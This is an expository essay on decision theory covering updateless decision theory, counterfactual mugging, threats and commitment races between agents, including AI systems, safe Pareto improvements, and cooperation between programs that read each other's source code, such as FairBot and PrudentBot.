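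*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another LessWrong post from 2009, asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 come from. If probabilities describe what somebody believes, your probability of heads is now 1. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that to apply UDT to a story like this one, we first have to construct a suitable prior from it. People who say that UDT recommends paying are assuming a prior that gives each side of the coin one half and contains nothing else of importance.

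That last assumption matters, as another of Nesov's commenters showed with a character called No-mega, who gives you the prize if you would have refused to pay in the mugging. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and the coin-tosser otherwise. With Yudkowsky's amounts, the policy of paying is worth 499,500(1 − *p*) and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000,000*p*, so refusing is the better policy if *p* is more than about one third.

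An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it meets the coin-tosser, but a UDT agent must keep using its prior probabilities. A defender of paying can reply that a predictor who rewards payers is just as likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. They cancel out if the prior gives them equal weight, but UDT does not specify what weight to give them.

### An agent that cannot learn

Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that does so can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, but the reverse is not always true. They conclude that choosing policies gives better results whenever the two methods disagree. This is true if we measure results by the agent's prior, but the prior may be inaccurate.

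Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance that it will find itself in Lizard World, where the lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update like everybody else. The agent actually lives on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, the agent will refuse every counterfactual mugging on Earth because of lizards that do not exist, and no amount of evidence about Earth will change this. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior is likely to include something like the lizards.

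In another of Demski's cases, the predictor returns every week, for ever, and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have brought $10,000 each week to anyone who would have paid. The calculation that favoured paying in the first week is unchanged in the hundredth, by which time you have given her $10,000. The usual appeal to long-run averages does not help, because there are no later tosses to offset your losses.

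To show what is missing, Demski describes a principle called Eventual Learning, under which the agent still chooses policies using old probabilities but eventually takes account of every observation. An agent that updates on each fact after a year would pay for 52 weeks and then stop. Before the toss, that policy would have been worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, the latest result would always be too recent to count, so the agent would go on paying and would profit on average. Demski's point is that people who say UDT solves a problem assume the agent has learned which problem it faces, and UDT may prevent it from learning that. Demski does not claim that every rational agent must follow Eventual Learning.

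### Possibilities the agent never considered

A prior can also omit a possibility. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility for the first time. They worry that AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking carefully.

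Their example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, after predicting what she will do. Alice gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she does not, −1 if the opponent drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if Alice's policy is never to swerve, and a crazy one always drives on. If the probability of a crazy opponent is *p*, never swerving is worth −10*p*. Swerving whenever the opponent drives on is worth −1, because every opponent will then drive on. Alice should be willing to swerve if *p* is above 1/10.

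Now suppose Alice has never considered that her opponent might be crazy. She commits to never swerving, expecting her opponent to give way. When the car keeps coming, she realises that the driver may be crazy. A closed-minded Alice ignores the thought and follows her plan. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she *should* have given to a crazy opponent before the game, had she thought of it. If her answer is one half, never swerving had an expected value of only −5, so she swerves.

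This is different from ordinary updating. If Alice decides that the right starting probability was 5%, never swerving was worth −0.5 and is still the better policy. So she drives on, even though a normal opponent would have swerved and she is about to crash. Similarly, an open-minded agent still pays after heads in the mugging, because it already knew that the coin might land that way. But if it had never imagined No-mega, it would have to decide how likely she should have seemed, and might then refuse to pay.

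An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal opponent who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers can drive on to make her think of them. Alice then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always give the best policy by the revised prior and also protect the agent from this exploitation. They would rather accept some exploitation than have Alice crash into drivers who really are crazy.

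They leave open how to choose the revised prior. One popular rule preserves the relative odds of the old possibilities but doesn't determine how likely the new one is. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three adds that reflecting on how to set priors could also justify a revision, even if the agent has thought of no new possibility.

Demski supports this with a story about designing an AI system. Suppose we know exactly what people value and have narrowed their prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe. We would want the system to find out which candidate is right and act on it, rather than give each a weight of one half forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse. An agent could therefore update on evidence about which prior is correct while ignoring how the coin landed.

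A defender of ordinary UDT may object that any agent that updates, even a little, will want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged, and that an agent able to see its own difficulty with learning would probably want to fix it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results on the conditions under which agents using versions of UDT keep their properties over time.

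*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, makes a more concrete proposal, which treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. If there is no agreement, the agent updates in the ordinary way. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains relative to ordinary updating. The lizards would get little from this bargain, because they have nothing to offer a hypothesis on which the agent lives on Earth.

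Whether the proposal recommends paying in the mugging depends on how we divide up the agent's prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, "heads" would lose $1,000 by paying and get nothing in return, so it will not agree to pay. It would agree if a second predictor made the opposite offer, asking for $1,000 after tails and rewarding payers after heads, because each hypothesis would then gain $999,000. A single hypothesis that covered both sides of the coin would favour paying without any bargain.

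### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Some versions of the mugging replace the coin toss with a mathematical fact. The predictor asks for $1,000 if the millionth digit of pi is odd. If it is even, she gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would have paid had it been odd. Someone who doesn't know the digit should want to be someone who pays, for the same reason as with the coin toss. But the coin could have landed the other way, whereas if the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which the predictor hands over the million.

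The right policy depends on how the predictor works out what you would have done. If she simply models you hearing that the digit is odd, you could adopt the rule "calculate the digit, and pay only if it is really even". When the digit is odd, you find that out and keep your money. When it is even, her model of you does the calculation, finds an even digit and pays, so you get the million.

To prevent this, she must also change the result of the calculation inside her model of you. That is fairly easy if your belief about the digit comes from a single calculation. It is much harder to say what you would do if 1 were an even number, because so many of your other beliefs depend on 1 being odd.

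*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a LessWrong post from 2013, holds that an agent too limited to calculate the digit should agree to pay. A more powerful agent that finds the digit obvious seems to have no reason to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, from 2012, shows how these verdicts conflict. An AI system that cannot calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The system tells its successor to pay, because doing so amounts to accepting a very favourable bet on the digit. The successor must then pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

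This successor is carrying out a commitment that its maker had good reason to give it. It is less clear why an agent that had *always* known the digit should pay. A general resolution would not cover the case, and caring about the world where the digit is even would mean caring about an impossible world. The agent could still have a reason to pay if it suspected that it was a simulation. Otherwise, it would have to accept a form of UDT that permanently assigns some prior probability to mathematical falsehoods, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to set that probability.

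### Dai's doubts

Dai has raised some of the most serious doubts about UDT. In 2023, Dai wrote that this line of research had mainly shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. Dai listed logical updatelessness as an open problem. Dai also listed two problems with applying UDT to people, who seem to have selfish values, which UDT has no room for, and who cannot inspect their own source code, unlike Dai's original agent.

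Another item on the list is a challenge to the claim that followers of UDT do better. Suppose that nine in ten members of a population follow UDT and the rest follow CDT. They meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), followers of UDT would get 1 each if they all defected. By cooperating, they get an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. But the followers of CDT defect and get an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no reason to convert. They can exploit the followers of UDT because nobody can recognise them, whereas Parfit's driver could tell that they wouldn't pay and would leave them in the desert.

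Dai has also had reservations about FDT and declined to co-author Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Dai thought ordinary conditional probabilities might be enough, without FDT's impossible suppositions.

More recently, Dai has said that they no longer fully endorse UDT, though it still seems better than any other specific theory. If Dai later follows something like UDT, it will be because it seems right at the time, not because of an earlier commitment. Dai finds it puzzling that someone who cares only about the real world should want to overrule their later self, who knows more about which world is real. One reply is that the later self also has different incentives, since a traveller at the cash machine can gain by not paying. This explains why the two selves disagree, but not which of them should decide.

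Dai more strongly opposes building UDT into AI systems. If the theory recommends its own continued use, a system that started with it would never give it up, even if the theory were wrong.

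## Threats: when several agents can commit

In the cases so far, one agent commits and everyone else follows a fixed rule. The driver, for example, always asks $1,000 and stops for anyone who seems likely to pay. But the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and costs the driver $100, so any fare in between would leave both better off than no rescue. A traveller who can commit to paying $1,000 could also commit to paying no more than $101. A driver with the same power could commit to leaving behind anyone who offers less than $999,000. If both make these commitments, the traveller dies and the driver earns nothing.

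### Threats and warnings

Suppose I say that I will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be worse for you but not for me, and a threat if X would be worse for both of us. A driver who says "I will leave you here" to someone who won't pay is giving a warning, because driving off saves the $100 cost of the trip. A driver who demands $999,000 from someone willing to pay $1,000 is making a threat, because driving off gives up a $900 profit.

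Warnings need no commitment, since the speaker will want to carry them out. Making a threat credible, like making the traveller's promise credible, is a commitment problem. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks which dispositions would be best for people who are all transparent and who all start out never self-denying. He considers three changes:

| New disposition | Most useful when | Effect on other people |
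|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises at a loss | everyone else does too | they usually gain as well |
| Carrying out threats at a loss | nobody else ignores threats | somebody loses |
| Ignoring threats at a loss | everyone else carries out threats | they cannot gain by threatening |

Promise-keepers can make agreements that create new benefits, as Hume's farmers could. People who carry out threats gain at others' expense, and people who ignore threats only avoid a loss. At first, each person would do best to adopt all three dispositions. But as others do the same, threats stop working because nobody gives in, and anyone who makes one by mistake will have to carry it out. Everyone could end up worse off than at the start, even though each had good reason to change. Parfit's firmest advice is therefore to become someone who keeps promises and ignores threats.

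This advice assumes that other people learn about the disposition before they make their threats. In Parfit's desert-island story, the slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, but only because the master had not already threatened to disregard such a change. Parfit notes that we can think of a threat-ignorer as someone who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. Making a threat and refusing to give in to one are then commitments of the same kind, and the outcome depends largely on who commits first.

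### Intending to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail, because spies or leaks would reveal it. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the enemy's leaders, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. The nation would therefore have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

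Kavka argues that it can be right to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the natural principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but an intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it prevents the attack, the retaliation never happens. When many lives are at stake and the intention will very probably prevent the attack, Kavka thinks this effect matters more than the small risk of having to retaliate.

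He then argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention. Such an agent knows it will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and is therefore "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". The toxin puzzle has the same structure, with a day's illness in place of the moral reasons.

Deterrence differs from the hitchhiker case in when the costly act falls due. The traveller pays after the policy of paying has worked, whereas the nation retaliates only after its policy has failed. Let *L* be the harm from an attack and *R* the further harm from retaliating. If the chance of attack is *q* for a nation that would retaliate and *r* for one that would not, retaliating is the better policy when

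(*r* − *q*)*L* > *qR*.

If the two harms are equal, this holds whenever the policy more than halves the chance of attack. A UDT agent that accepted these figures would retaliate after an attack, even if it cared about the people it would kill and had counted their deaths in *R*. Retaliation fails Gauthier's 1994 test, because carrying out a failed threat leaves the nation worse off than if it had never made one.

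In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis sides with Kavka against Gauthier's earlier support for carrying out such threats. He adds that if the stakes are high enough, it would be immoral to pursue one's ends irrationally, so the moral paradox and the paradox about rationality become the same paradox.

### Two agents who both want 80

A simple bargaining game shows the role of timing most clearly. Two agents are dividing 100. Each can commit to demanding 80, or stay flexible and accept what the other leaves. If both stay flexible, they split the money equally.

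| | B commits to 80 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 80 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |
| A stays flexible | 20, 80 | 50, 50 |

If B learns that A has committed, B can commit too and get nothing, or accept 20. B accepts, so committing first raises A's share from 50 to 80. B would gain just as much by committing before A.

Now suppose neither agent can see whether the other has committed. An agent who thinks the other has committed with probability *q* expects 80(1 − *q*) from committing and 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*) from staying flexible. Committing is better if *q* is below 60%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with a probability of 60%, so they clash 36% of the time and each expects 32, compared with the 50 each would get if neither could commit.

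An agent in this game can benefit from being slow to learn what the other has done. Suppose A knows that B won't hear of A's commitment until B has made its own. A then cannot make B back down by committing early, and if B seems likely to demand 80, A should settle for 20. Kavka credits Schelling with the general point that someone who wants to deter others may benefit from lacking information, having fewer options or being irrational.

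Being hard to predict can also help. If A is sure that B would accept 20, A should commit. But if A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B would accept, committing is worth 48 to A, which is less than the 50 from an equal split. B then gets 50 by being hard to predict, whereas Parfit's traveller needed to be predictable. Unpredictability helps only an agent who might give in, because one who would certainly refuse 20 does better when others know it.

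### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when agents like these each try to commit first. He considers agents who choose only by the consequences of their options, regardless of how those options arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves.

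An agent can move "first" in such a race even if it acts later. If B works out on Monday that A will commit on Tuesday, and lowers its demand in response, A has in effect moved first. The effective order depends on how much each agent knows about the other when it commits. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have thought carefully, although both would benefit if they learned more beforehand.

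Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and one has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 33 to the system with limited needs and 67 to the other. If each adopts the standard that favours it, their demands add up to about 117, and they fight because each thinks it is resisting a bully.

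Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might fail to foresee this, because the race would put pressure on them to commit while they were still too ignorant. He also thinks AI systems could make more dangerous commitments than people can, because altering code is easier than binding oneself for life. He is not certain that the problem is serious, but he recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and says he is now glad he could not commit himself to anything.

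Agents can also clash simply because they learn of each other's commitments too late. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out. One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay that gives agents time to notice a clash and withdraw their commitments, but each might wait for the other to withdraw.

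### Does UDT avoid the race?

Defenders of UDT often say that its followers refuse to pay blackmailers. Whether they should refuse depends on how the blackmailer chooses victims. Suppose the blackmailer threatens people who would pay with probability *a* and people who would refuse with probability *b*. If paying costs *c* and the threatened harm costs *D*, refusing is the better policy when

*bD* < *ac*.

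In the retro blackmail case, the AI system can pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Refusing is therefore better if refusers receive fewer than two thirds as many threats as payers. The researcher easily meets this condition, so UDT recommends refusing. If the researcher released the virus against everyone, *a* would equal *b*, and UDT would recommend paying.

A blackmailer that can commit has a reason to threaten everyone, whatever it predicts they will do. If potential victims adapt to this policy, they will pay. But if the blackmailer adapts to the victims' policy, they should refuse, and it will make no threats. Each side wants the other to adapt, and the advice to choose the policy that looks best from one's prior does not settle which side will.

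UDT solves the problem for two exact copies dividing 100. Each knows that the other will choose as it does, so committing leads to 0 and staying flexible leads to 50. The choices of two agents who reason differently may not be linked in this way. Suppose each initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has committed. Committing then has an expected value of 0.6 × 80 = 48, against 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 38 for staying flexible, so both commit. An agent that updated on discovering the other's commitment could still get 20 by giving in, but a UDT agent whose policy is to demand 80 whatever it observes gets nothing.

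The agent could adopt a policy of giving in whenever it sees that the other has committed. This would avoid a disastrous clash, but an opponent who predicted the policy would exploit it by committing. If the agent instead ignored what the opponent did, the opponent could not influence its choice, but the two might clash.

This trade-off applies to thinking as well as to observation. An agent learns about a sensible opponent just by working out what that opponent would do, and may then feel forced to give in. An agent afraid of this might commit after a few seconds' thought, relying on whatever crude opinions it already had. It also can't safely learn everything and then decide which facts to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

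UDT removes the conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves, but two UDT agents with different priors can still adopt policies that are disastrous together. Greater intelligence may not solve this problem, since a more capable agent may face equally complicated opponents. Open-minded updatelessness does not solve it either, because opponents can exploit an agent's willingness to reconsider.

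### Improving a game without deciding who wins

Agents who can make binding agreements could agree to split the money equally, but they may not both want to. If A and B each expect to get 80 while the other gives in, neither will accept 50. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a similar example, in which you choose whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play Chicken, and game theory does not give a single answer to that.

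In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed looking for *safe* Pareto improvements to a game. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. It is safe if this is guaranteed even when nobody knows, or the players disagree about, how the original game would have gone.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the following example for a version of Chicken:

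| Player 1, Player 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Dare, Swerve | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

The players first commit to a rule that assigns actions and payments to each pair of written choices. They then write their choices on paper instead of playing directly. For example, if player 1 writes "swerve" and player 2 writes "dare", player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, which gives them 6 and 1. Player 1 then pays player 2 four units, leaving them with 2 and 5.

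Each of player 1's new payoffs is 0.8 times the old one plus 1.2, and player 2's payoffs stay the same. This rescaling does not change which options a player prefers, so the players should make the same choices on paper as they would have in the original game. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), an earlier paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, states this as a formal assumption. The assumption is plausible for players who care only about payoffs, but might fail for players who treat the paper game less seriously.

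The same method cannot help our two agents. In three of the four outcomes, the agents already split the whole 100, so neither can get more unless the other gets less. The payoffs of 20, 50 and 80 must therefore stay the same, and any rescaling that leaves them unchanged also leaves the 0 unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution for such games is to sell an outsider the right to the money a clash would waste. Our agents would write down their demands and bind themselves never to actually clash. If both wrote "80", they would share out the 100 and then hand all of it to the outsider, so they would still get nothing from the division. If the outsider expects their demands to clash 36% of the time, the right is worth 36. The agents sell it beforehand and keep 18 each, which raises what each can expect from 32 to 50.

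The sale must not affect how the agents play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore require that the agents make no other commitments before the sale, that the buyer cannot influence them, and that the agents learn nothing about each other from the price. Keeping the price secret until after play would meet the last condition. The agents must also be able to transfer whatever they value, which may be harder with territory or lives than with money.

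### Making clashes less costly

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) propose that agents renegotiate when their original demands clash. According to DiGiovanni, their version can leave each agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely. In our game, each agent would then get at least 20 instead of 0 when demands clash. If the agents got exactly 20 each and committed as often as before, each agent's expected payoff would rise from 32 to 39.2.

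But the agents might commit more often than before. Once a clash is worth 20, demanding 80 is never worse than staying flexible. If both always demanded 80, each would get 20, less than the 32 they could expect without the improvement. DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other had not joined the agreement. The existing results also assume that the agents commit independently, that each can check how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and that they do not expect agents who stay outside the agreement to bargain harder against those who join.

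DiGiovanni describes two other ways to make conflict less harmful. Agents could bargain as usual but, if they failed to agree, simulate a war and honour its result instead of fighting. An agent could also give its successor a surrogate goal, such as preserving a worthless object, that the successor cares about slightly more than the agent's real goal. Threats would then tend to target the object, and carrying one out would destroy nothing the original agent valued. The successor would still have to make the same concessions as before, or opponents would have no reason to accept the arrangement.

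Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which creates a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this in randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make them harder to agree on, because each player could seek a larger share of the gains. An early commitment could also rule out an improvement altogether. DiGiovanni's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, includes tests of whether current models recommend commitments of this kind.

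### Revealing a secret only to a bound opponent

Even agents who agree on how to divide things may fight because one of them has a secret. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack.

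Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each country 10. The second country would win 60% of the time if strong and 20% if weak, so it can expect 50 from war if strong and 10 if weak. The first country thinks there is a 20% chance that the second is strong. Offering 50 would ensure peace and leave the first country with 50. Offering 10 would satisfy only a weak opponent, but it gives the first country an expected 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. The first country therefore offers 10, and if the second country is strong, they fight.

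If the first country knew that its opponent was strong, they could agree on 40 for the first and 60 for the second, which would leave each 10 better off than a war. But if the second country would lose 15 in an attack on its weak point, inspection could leave it with 45, less than the 50 it can expect from fighting. The strong country therefore has a good reason to keep silent, whereas in many situations the ability to prove one's strength is enough to bring out the truth, because silence looks like weakness.

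DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each country make disclosure conditional on the other's commitments. The second country would admit inspectors only if the first had bound itself to offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone. Otherwise it would reveal nothing and follow a policy chosen to punish the first country. They prove that agents with such powers can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including outcomes that waste nothing, provided that each agent gets at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it.

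The proof requires commitments that others can inspect and private information that nobody can falsify. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities and presented the result as an ideal to work towards. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their strategies or source code.

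The result also does not determine which outcome the agents will choose. If the second country is strong, any split that gives it between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both countries as war. Each country could still try to be the first to commit to its preferred end of that range.

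## Programs that read each other's source code

DiGiovanni and Clifton's two countries can avoid war only if each can inspect the other's commitments. The evidence on lie detection suggests that people are hard to inspect, but a program's source code can be made available for anyone to read. A driver with a copy of the traveller's source code would not need to rely on signs such as blushing, because the code determines what the traveller will do in town.

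### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, began with an old idea of John von Neumann's: a computer can treat a program both as instructions to carry out and as a text to compare with other texts. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma once, by submitting programs that choose for them. Each program can read the other's code, and both players submit this one:

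```
if other_program == my_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2. A player who submitted any other program would get at most 1, because the texts would differ and the other player's program would defect. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

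The same method works when the players have different roles, because a program can look up which player it is acting for. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver and the traveller could each submit the same text, with instructions for both roles. If the texts match, the driver's copy stops and the traveller's copy pays on arrival. If they differ, the driver's copy leaves and the traveller's copy refuses to pay. A traveller who deleted the instruction to pay would be left in the desert, because the texts would no longer match.

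Tennenholtz proves more generally that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could secure if all the others were trying to minimize their payoff. This works because the programs can punish anyone who submits a different text. The driver and the traveller can each hold the other's payoff to zero, so the method can support any fare from $101 to $999,000, and they still have to bargain over the fare.

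The method is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy of the program. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. Each could carry a list of acceptable variants, but somebody would have to write the list in advance, and the programs would still defect against any harmless program missing from it.

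It would be better for a program to respond to what its opponent does than to how its opponent is written. It could run its opponent and copy the choice, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program cooperate without looking with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and it always ends in cooperation. Someone who instead submitted a program that always defects would get an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs of this kind, which respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

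### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of simulations. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

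When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 determines which one occurs. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

A consistent system cannot prove, for every statement S, that if S is provable, then S is true. If it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only when it can already prove S. This is surprising because "if S is provable, then S" sounds trivial.

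Now suppose that two programmers have written FairBots independently, in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The argument has five steps:

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. If B has a proof, the first FairBot will find it and cooperate, so A is true. Anyone can verify this by reading the code.
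2. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. By step 1, A and B would then both be true. So we have proved that *if* "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the programs to be alike in any other way. They can even use different axioms, within limits. A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length gives the same result if the length limit is high enough.

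The FairBots cooperate because they look for proofs of *cooperation*. Another program might look for a proof that its opponent will defect, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same argument with "defect" in place of "cooperate", even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when this trusting program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, a question that had been open since 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and the trusting program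 cooperates.

### A driver that reads code

A driver's program could follow FairBot's rule and stop only if it can prove that the traveller will pay. The proof is easy if the traveller's program pays whenever it receives the input "in town". That program never reads the driver's code, so the driver can run it on that input and check that it pays.

But a traveller also has a reason to read the driver's code, because being a payer only loses money if the driver rescues everybody. FairBot has a corresponding fault, since it cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and illustrate it with someone who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. One can describe this as the virus cooperating, but nobody would go out and infect their friends in return.

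Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. Similarly, a prudent traveller would pay only if it could prove both that the driver rescues it and that the driver would leave behind a traveller who refuses to pay. It therefore keeps its $1,000 when the driver rescues everyone. When the driver rescues only those who provably pay, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity as it does for two FairBots, so the driver stops and the traveller pays.

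PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for its second proof. To show that the driver would leave a refuser behind, the traveller has to show that the driver will not find a proof that the refuser pays. If arithmetic contained a contradiction, one could prove anything, including that the refuser pays. The traveller therefore has to add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

Barasz and colleagues deny that their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The programs must exchange code with perfect reliability, and the proofs may take impractically long to find. No program is the best one to submit, because for any program somebody could write an opponent that singles it out for punishment. Cooperation can also fail with an opponent that would reciprocate it, if that opponent's reasoning is too complicated. For any program in their framework that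 defects against unconditional defectors, there are cautious versions of FairBot with which it fails to cooperate.

### A traveller who can out-compute the driver

The driver in all these examples can work out what the traveller will do. In 2010, Gary Drescher asked what happens when the agent has more computing power than the predictor, a problem known as "agent simulates predictor".

Suppose the driver's program is short, and the traveller has a copy of it and a very fast computer. A traveller who follows UDT does not update on being in town, but it does use the results of its own calculations. Before weighing its options, it runs the driver's program, learns what the driver will forecast, and then treats that forecast as a fixed mathematical fact. Refusing is $1,000 better if the driver stops and no worse if the driver leaves, so the traveller decides to refuse. The driver cannot simulate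 the traveller step by step but can follow this reasoning, so it forecasts a refusal and drives off. A traveller whose computer was too slow to run the driver's program would have treated the forecast as depending on its choice, and would have paid and got home.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by another LessWrong contributor, orthonormal, describes two formal versions of the problem, one due to Vladimir Slepnev. Both use the boxes and sums of Newcomb's original problem. The agent looks for a proof that some act will earn it $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act will earn it $1,000,000, and so on down, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do.

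| Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| strong axioms, limited search | weak axioms, unlimited search | takes one box, gets $1,000,000 |
| weak axioms, unlimited search | strong axioms, limited search | takes both boxes, gets $1,000 |

The strong axioms are those of standard set theory, which can prove that the weaker axioms of arithmetic are reliable. In the first version, the agent can therefore prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it takes one. Taking one box thus earns $1,000,000, so the agent does so.

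In the second version, the agent can retrace the predictor's whole search and learn the forecast, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the forecast is correct. If it learned that the box held the million, it would prove that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and would take both. The predictor can prove this, so it leaves the box empty.

In these models, the agent is harmed because it knows the forecast but cannot show that it is accurate. A commenter on the post suggested that taking both boxes may be right for an agent in that position. This is a reasonable defence of the agent in the model, but it would not help a traveller who had good reason to trust the driver and could still calculate the forecast.

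The problem shows that an updateless agent has to do more than ignore its observations, because it also learns by thinking. The same difficulty arose with the digit of pi, but here the traveller loses $1,000,000 because it knows too much mathematics.

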